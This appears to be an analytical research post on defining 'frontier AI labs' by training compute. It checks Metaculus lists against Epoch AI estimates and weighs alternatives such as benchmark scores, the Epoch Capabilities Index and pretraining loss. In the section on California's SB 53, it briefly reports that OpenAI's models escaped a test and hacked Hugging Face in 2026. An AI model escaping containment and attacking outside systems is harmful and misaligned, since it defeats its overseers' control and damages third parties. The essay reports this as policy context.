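With a band of two orders of magnitude, the threshold in April is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Baidu, LG, Meta and Hugging Face join OpenAI, Google and SenseTime on the list of qualifying developers. Yandex and Amazon may or may not qualify, because we have only an upper bound of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for their largest models.

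By December the wider band includes at least nine Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, Tencent, the phone maker vivo and several startups. That is too many for a useful list of frontier labs. The true number may be higher, because Epoch AI warns that its coverage of Chinese models may still be worse despite a special effort to find them.

The Chinese company Tigerobo shows why the rule should credit developers only with their own training. Epoch estimates that Tigerobo's TigerBot-70B took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, enough for the wider band. But most of that compute was Meta's training of Llama 2 70B, which Tigerobo built on. Tigerobo's own share was between 1 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the company isn't among the 21.

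Under a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI was the only qualifying developer for most of 2023. Inflection qualified on November 22, if its rounded compute figure is accurate, and Google qualified on December 6. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI places at or above this threshold, only four date from 2023, and two of those are versions of GPT-4. The factor-of-ten rule gives the same list for December, because no developer's largest training run had an estimate between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

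Under Epoch's top-ten rule, by contrast, the same eight developers qualified in December as before Gemini Ultra. The ten largest runs by then were Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4, Inflection-2, PaLM 2, Titan, SenseChat, Claude 2, Falcon-180B and Grok-1. A very large new run takes only one of the ten places, so it can't remove five companies at once.

The older cutoff of five that Epoch AI has used would leave only OpenAI, Google and Inflection.

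### Testing the April 2023 list

The Metaculus list of April 28, 2023, copied in *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and puts Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face about a factor of ten away from qualifying. Epoch's figures support including OpenAI and, narrowly, Google DeepMind. They are not enough to confirm or rule out Anthropic, and Microsoft's inclusion is the hardest to explain.

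Microsoft's largest model was Megatron-Turing NLG, which it built with Nvidia in 2021. Training used 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5.6% of GPT-4's compute, so Microsoft falls short of the threshold by almost half. That figure may be too high, because the model has 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, which gives only 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the counting method. The higher figure is a little more than a third larger, which is about what recomputing the forward pass to save memory would add. If that explains the gap, the lower figure is the one to compare with other labs, and Microsoft had 4.1% of GPT-4's compute.

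Excluding Meta is correct if GPT-4 is the record. LLaMA-65B used 2.6% of GPT-4's compute, and Meta would have needed 3.8 times LLaMA-65B's compute to qualify. That is less than the "~10x" on the list, though that figure may have been only a rough upper limit for all four companies. Meta first passed the threshold in April 2024 with Llama 3 70B, which used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

If PaLM is used as the record, the threshold falls to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This explains why Microsoft is on the list, since Megatron-Turing NLG passes easily, but not why Meta is missing, since LLaMA-65B has twice the compute it needs. Hugging Face's BLOOM also passes, because its final run took more than a million chip-hours, which implies at least 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP at 30% utilization. Baidu, Nvidia and LG qualify too, but they aren't on the list. The list therefore doesn't match the developers that qualify with either GPT-4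 or PaLM as the record.

A threshold above 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and no higher than 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP would include Microsoft and exclude Meta. To have used such a threshold, the list's author must have put GPT-4 at roughly 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper part of that range is inside Epoch's 90% interval, so an estimate there could be reasonable.

Metaculus evidently didn't count Baidu as a frontier lab, because in May it opened a question about whether China would ever have one. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan used 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, so a threshold that includes Microsoft but excludes Baidu has to fall in the narrow range between 1.04 and 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP. If the lower figure for Megatron-Turing NLG is right, no such threshold exists, because Microsoft's run was smaller than Baidu's.

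The top-ten rule doesn't help either, because if the different versions of PaLM are counted as one model, the April top ten includes LG and Baidu as well as Microsoft.

Microsoft was most likely on the April list because of its reputation or its partnership with OpenAI. A year later, when Rahman and colleagues described how Epoch searched for large models, they listed the "major frontier labs" as Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are the same companies as on the April list, with Google and DeepMind named separately. They didn't derive that group from training compute, so it probably reflects how people in the field used the term. Whoever wrote the April list may have started from the same names. If they credited Microsoft with GPT-4, that would also explain why it was included.

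Microsoft wasn't a frontier lab at any point in 2023 under a rule that credits only the organization that trained a model. In Epoch's table, which runs to March 2025, Microsoft's own models never caught up with the frontier, and its largest is still Megatron-Turing NLG.

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues found that Meta and Hugging Face were among the five organizations with the most confirmed models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, along with Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. A developer can train many large models without training one near the compute record, so both companies would have ranked much higher by number of large models than they do under the factor-of-ten rule.

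### A frontier lab in a non-democracy

PeterWildeford asked whether a non-democracy would have a frontier lab before 2026. The question opened on May 2, 2023, and resolved Yes as of September 6, almost certainly because of Falcon-180B. Epoch gives the same date for the model, and its developer, TII, is a government institute in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies.

Metaculus' summary of the question doesn't name the model, but other candidates are easy to rule out. TigerBot-70B also dates from September 6, but it fell below the threshold even counting Meta's share of its training. Tencent's Hunyuan model, announced a day later, was trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 57% of the threshold.

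Some indirect confirmation also comes from Manifold, where a commenter on *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important* wrote that the Emirates had produced the first frontier model from outside the United States. The commenter cited a related Metaculus question on whether there would be a frontier lab outside the US before 2026.

The resolution also narrows down the threshold Metaculus used. It can't have been above Falcon's 3.76 × 10^24 FLOP, and it must have been above Baidu's 1.04 × 10^24, or Baidu's model would have settled the question before it opened. The record, which is ten times the threshold, was therefore between 1.04 and 3.76 × 10^25 FLOP. That range fits GPT-4 and excludes PaLM.

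If Metaculus had accepted the estimate of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP for SenseTime's SenseChat, the answer would have been Yes from the start, because the model launched three weeks before the question opened. Metaculus either didn't have that estimate or didn't trust it. Resolving the question today with Epoch's latest figures would also give Yes, but the qualifying company would be SenseTime and the date would be almost five months earlier.

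### A frontier lab in China

The question by dschwarz and will_aldred on a Chinese frontier lab resolved Yes on May 28, 2024. Their companion question, on when a Chinese lab would train a model with at least 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, resolved the same day. They had also opened both questions on the same day, so one decision probably settled both. The forecast shown for the companion question is July 3, 2024, about five weeks too late.

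Neither question's summary identifies the model, and no Chinese model in *Compute-intensive models* dates from May 28. These are the main candidates:

| Model | Developer | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | At least 2.1 × 10^24 | At least 5.0 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseChat | SenseTime | April 10, 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | January 17, 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
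| MegaScale production model | ByteDance and Peking University | February 23, 2024 | 3.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Yi-Large | 01.AI | May 13, 2024 | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | June 7, 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

Qwen2-72B came out ten days too late. Yi-Large has the closest earlier release date, but its estimated training compute is 14% below even the lower threshold. That estimate assumes 01.AI used 3 trillion tokens, as it did for its earlier models. With 3.5 trillion tokens, Yi-Large would just qualify, so someone who assumed a higher token count in May 2024 could have included it.

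ByteDance built MegaScale to train models on more than 10,000 chips. The company reported a production run that lasted "several weeks" on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Assuming the run lasted three weeks, Epoch estimates that it used 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a two-week run would meet the lower threshold. But the MegaScale paper appeared three months before the resolution, and ByteDance never released the model.

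GLM-4, from the startup Zhipu AI, is the best candidate, though the evidence is thin. It is the only one of the five models that also passes the threshold set by Gemini Ultra, by then the largest known training run. It may also explain why Metaculus resolved a separate question about a Chinese frontier model on February 15, 2024. That question opened on January 11, and GLM-4 is the only Chinese model in Epoch's table between those dates that passes either threshold.

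If Metaculus made the decision in May, it can't have used Epoch's current estimate, which relies on Zhipu's statement in a June 2024 paper that it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens. The other input, 200 billion parameters, is a guess without a source. Epoch labels the estimate "Likely" in its main table but "high-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The more cautious label is more convincing. If the error is tenfold for GLM-4's estimate and threefold for Gemini Ultra's, GLM-4 has a 71% chance of passing the higher threshold.

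A true factor-of-ten rule would have required 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP by May 2024, but the companion question kept the requirement at 2.1 × 10^24. If Metaculus used the lower number for both questions, it was applying a fixed threshold based on GPT-4, and a Chinese developer could qualify with only 4% of the record training compute.

Chinese developers were close to the edge of the band for some time afterward. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the leading Chinese models would need about two years to reach the training compute then typical of leading models elsewhere. Their training compute was growing 2.9 times a year, so the estimate implies a gap of roughly eightfold, just inside a factor of ten.

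## Checking whether compute picks out the leading labs

A developer can pass a compute threshold with a mediocre model or build a good model in a run too small to qualify, and both happened in 2023. Compute has become an even weaker guide to capability since then, because developers now get much more out of each operation.

### Compute and test scores in 2023

In 2023, developers quoted MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, more often than any other test. The table lists their reported scores alongside Epoch AI's compute estimates.

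| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4 | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 240% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 86.4% |
| Inflection-2 | 48% | 79.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 35% | 78.3% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | 78.5% |
| Falcon-180B | 18% | about 70% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4% | 68.9% |

Developers ran the exam in slightly different ways (Anthropic had Claude 2 reason step by step before answering), so a gap of a point or two means little. Claude 2 and Gemini Ultra can't count as evidence here, because their compute estimates rely partly or wholly on test scores. The other five models rank in the same order by compute and by exam score. OpenAI, which had the largest training run for most of the year, also had the best model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's stay at the top of Epoch's capability index as a record.

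The gaps between models in this order are very uneven. Falcon-180B used 4.6 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B but scored only a point or two higher. On Mertens and colleagues' slope, a rise of 0.79 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, Falcon would have scored about 79%, level with Claude 2. This comparison is rough because the slope comes from a harder version of the exam.

Falcon-180B did even worse with users. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, its chat version ranked below that of Llama 2 70B at the end of 2023. TII's fine-tuning may partly explain this, since the site ranks finished chatbots. Falcon-180B put TII over the factor-of-ten line in September, although it was far behind the leading models and users preferred Llama 2 70B, which left Meta below the line.

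Anthropic, by contrast, fell below the line in December by the central estimate, even though its Claude models ranked just behind OpenAI's GPT-4 models on the site. Capability is also hard to rank, because exam results and user ratings can differ. Users rated the first Claude above Claude 2, although Claude 2 did better on exams and probably took more compute.

Inflection-2 is a better example of the rule working. Inflection AI qualified in December, and its model scored about as well as Claude 2 and PaLM 2. But Chatbot Arena didn't include the model, so there is no comparable user ranking. Most of the company's staff left for Microsoft in March 2024, so one large training run is weak evidence that a lab will still be competing a few months later.

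### Better algorithms and mixture-of-experts designs

In Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency is about sixfold a year. A developer would then need only a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, better methods make up for a tenfold difference in compute in

1 / log10(6) ≈ 1.3 years,

or about 15 months. A lab at the very bottom of the factor-of-ten band could match the record model if its methods were 15 months newer.

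Inflection-2 shows why this rate is unreliable for a single lab. Inflection AI finished training it about 15 months after OpenAI finished GPT-4, using half as much compute. If Inflection AI had achieved the full sixfold yearly gain over OpenAI's 2022 methods, that compute would have been equivalent to more than four times GPT-4's. But Inflection-2 scored seven points lower than GPT-4. Leading labs keep many of their best methods secret, so a smaller lab can be well behind them in efficiency as well as in compute. In that case, the rule makes the smaller lab look closer to the leaders than it is.

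One of the better-known improvements is the mixture-of-experts design. Adding experts gives a model more parameters to store what it has learned, while the compute per token stays about the same. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion per token. Each training token therefore took less than a fifth as much compute as it did for Llama 2 70B, yet Mixtral beat Llama 2 70B on most of the benchmarks Mistral AI reported. On Chatbot Arena, it was roughly level with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1.

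Mistral AI didn't publish the number of training tokens, but the counting method still rules the model out. To reach even the lower line of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, Mixtral would have needed

(2.1 × 10^24) / (6 × 13 × 10^9) ≈ 27 trillion tokens,

about twice the leaked figure for GPT-4. The December line would have required 64 trillion. Mixtral wasn't the best model in the world, but it was about as good as some models from labs that everyone called frontier labs, and it missed the line by a wide margin.

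### Distillation and synthetic data

In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind examined how well compute-based policies track capability. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. They found that this has become steadily less true, partly because developers now use compute in ways that the usual total leaves out.

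In distillation, for example, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", including the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. A full count would include the compute used to train the teacher and produce its outputs, but most rules count only the student's training run.

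Distillation can distort a compute-based list of labs, depending on who owns the teacher model. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from its own larger model, Behemoth. Because Meta had announced Behemoth, a rule based on each developer's largest training run would count it for Meta anyway. But a lab that distills a rival's model gets much of the benefit of a huge run that the rule would not count toward that lab.

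Developers also use models to write training text, known as synthetic data. Microsoft used a stronger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to generate this data for its small model phi-4, which took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. The EU counts synthetic data generation toward its threshold, but President Biden's executive order didn't. Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates, so a list built on its database will too.

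### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between training compute and capability more than anything else. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI judges that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

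Some of that gain came from letting o1 work longer on each answer, which isn't training. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it tracked one model, R1-Zero, through training. R1-Zero scored 10% on a hard mathematics contest, AIME 2024, when reinforcement learning began, and 71% after 8,000 steps. That stage took about 20% as much compute as pretraining, so under a rule that adds up FLOP, it raises the total by less than the error in most estimates.

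Anthropic's December 2026 disclosures allow a comparison of several OpenAI models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese technology blog 极客慢生活 (2026) gives two more models from the same data.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
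|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a much bigger pretraining run. It has the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models. Epoch AI has concluded that GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI would still have stayed on a list based on compute, because a developer qualifies by its largest run. But a rival could have outperformed OpenAI's largest model in 2025 with a much smaller run.

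The best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth in training compute for the largest language models didn't speed up in the same way. The faster growth in scores began roughly when reasoning models arrived. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused it, but the timing alone can't prove that.

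This gap could narrow again. Compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025. At that rate, reasoning training that used a tenth as much compute as pretraining would have matched it within five months. Growth that fast had to slow once reasoning training took up a large share of a lab's chips. But a lab that uses a lot of compute for both stages will have a larger total, and total compute including reinforcement learning may then track capability better than it did for o1.

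### Compute as a first filter

Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI and its coauthors would still have governments use compute as a first filter, followed by tests. They see much the same practical advantages in compute, and they expect the most capable models to keep coming from the biggest spenders.

The 2023 evidence supports using compute as a first filter. The two-orders-of-magnitude band for December would have included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection AI and Meta, and anyone could then have removed most of the other developers by checking their models' scores. It contains more than 20 developers, which is too many for a final list but no great problem for a first filter. The factor-of-ten band is riskier because it can exclude a leading lab before anyone checks its models' scores. By central estimates, it would have excluded Anthropic in December.

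A lab's total compute may reveal more than the compute used for any one run. Large labs use most of their compute on experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for developing a model at up to four times that of its final run, and labs have since become much larger businesses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use all their compute and have an independent auditor verify the figures. In the paper's illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable and 19% on serving customers.

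Total resources would have been a good way to identify the leading labs in 2023. That August, Patel and Nishball named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta as the main companies with unusually large numbers of chips for their researchers. Their list did not include TII or SenseTime. It did include Meta, eight months before Meta trained a model above the December line, and X, whose owner had just founded xAI. Having the chips let these companies train large models later, whereas TII had rented its cluster from Amazon.

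Chip ownership is an imperfect measure because companies also own chips for purposes other than training frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft rent theirs to customers, and Meta uses many to recommend posts and advertisements. An outsider would need something like Larsen and Dean's breakdown to separate those uses, and no lab had published one for 2023.

### Anthropic's proposal for a lower legal threshold

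In January 2025, Caputo pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing frontier AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce the most advanced models, just as companies were turning to reasoning. California passed SB 53 later that year with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, its supporters had narrowed it in response to opposition by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation.

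The threshold mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

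Anthropic had supported SB 53 but called its threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish gave the reasons in December, when he disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. 凤凰网 reports that he argued the higher threshold alone can miss very capable models, and blamed reliance on it for the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face incident. He thinks many recent gains have come from better algorithms as well as more compute, and that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. He wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities and the pace of AI-assisted research as well as the size of a single training run.

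McCandlish also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. This makes the proposal more credible than a call for rules that would burden only competitors. But a company that already has safety staff and published policies can comply more cheaply than a startup, so Anthropic might still gain from a lower threshold.

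A single cut to the threshold won't stay adequate for long. President Biden's order first used 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, 32 months before Anthropic made its proposal. If efficiency improved sixfold a year throughout that period, a model in June 2026 could match a 10^26 model of 2023 with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Cutting the threshold to 10^25 would make up for 15 of those 32 months. According to Epoch AI, regular cuts could deal with better pretraining, but the deeper problem is that reinforcement learning and distillation change what a given amount of compute can do, and nobody yet knows by how much.

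backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor only large clusters of chips, because a cluster too small to be monitored might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. If so, the monitoring threshold would have to keep falling, and more and more clusters would exceed it.

10^25 FLOP is still a poor threshold for deciding which labs lead, because by 2025 a company could pass it with 2% of the compute of the largest known training run. Lawmakers have good reason to include such companies in safety law, but a list of frontier labs has to leave most of them out.

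California may end up relying less on a threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most direct substitute for compute is a measure of capability itself. Single benchmarks make poor substitutes because models soon score close to 100%, and because few models from different years take the same tests. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their scores on B make it possible to compare the difficulty of A and C. With enough overlaps, a computer can place every model and every test on one scale. In Ho and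 colleagues' method, a model's expected score on a test is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to all the known scores gives every c, d and a together.

A factor-of-ten rule makes no sense for the ECI, because the scale has no natural zero. An ECI rule would need to use a gap in points or months, such as "within a year of the best score". For 2023, such a rule would have classified TII and Anthropic better than compute did, because it would have been based on their models' results.

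The ECI would miss models that nobody outside the lab can test, including the strongest unreleased ones. Developers also can't use it before training to determine whether the finished model will count. According to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch gives priority to frontier models, so results for smaller ones are less complete. This means a small lab with a surprisingly good model is the most likely to lack a score.

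The index also can't reliably separate rivals that are a point or two apart. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158. And a single number can hide large differences in what models are good at. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on certain visual and abstract puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, and it replaces the single scale with four. A lab could then lead on one scale and trail on another, so whoever writes the rule would have to choose which scales count.

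### Pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by how well their models predict text before any reinforcement learning. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p,

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability given to each correct token. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, which is as much uncertainty as choosing between two equally likely tokens.

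Pachocki expects important new capabilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. OpenAI has published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times faster.

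Loss has an advantage over compute for ranking labs because it reflects efficiency. A lab with better data and algorithms reaches a lower loss with the same number of operations. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss "directionally much better than just compute".

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it to set a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89, for example, would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its more capable o3. According to Lorica, Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the delay to find better training methods.

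Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at the same loss still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best such models (95% interval 35–75%). Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume the same of closed models, but if it does hold for them, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

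Comparing labs by loss also requires a common way to count tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read a passage that one developer splits into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first model has a loss of 0.90 per token, the second has a loss of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's critical range, although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

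The test text is also a problem, because OpenAI used its own private code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily make a shared dataset, but they warn that developers could game it. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on normal text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

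These objections are more serious for a safety limit than for a list of labs, because a lab trying to stay under a limit wants its loss to look high, while a lab that wants to be known as a leader has no reason to hide a good result. For 2023, outsiders could measure the loss of Falcon-180B and Llama 2 themselves, since both can be downloaded, but they would need the developers' help with most other contenders.

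### Research spending and lists of names

A test based on AI research spending would include a lab whose best work is in algorithms or reinforcement learning, as long as the lab pays for that work. One of the size tests in the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, is spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development. Other size tests include a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 AI employees and a training run above 10^26 FLOP. To qualify, a company would also need to control AI systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would define (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

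The capability test is useful because a spending test alone would include many large technology companies that spend heavily on AI for advertising, shopping and cars without training leading models. A spending test would also miss an efficient newcomer. Private companies rarely publish their research budgets, and those that do can decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. For 2023, a spending test would probably have ranked Meta, Amazon and Microsoft ahead of Anthropic.

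A plain list of companies is the easiest rule to apply and needs no estimates. A list of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have matched most people's idea of the leaders throughout 2023, and it would have kept Anthropic in December. But someone has to choose the names, usually by reputation, which is probably why Microsoft was on the April 2023 list with no model to justify it. A list also misses newcomers. The Metaculus question about a pause left out xAI, and a list written in 2023 would also have left out DeepSeek, whose reasoning models came close to OpenAI's two years later. For a question that closes within a few months, the risk of missing one is small, and naming the companies is probably the best choice.
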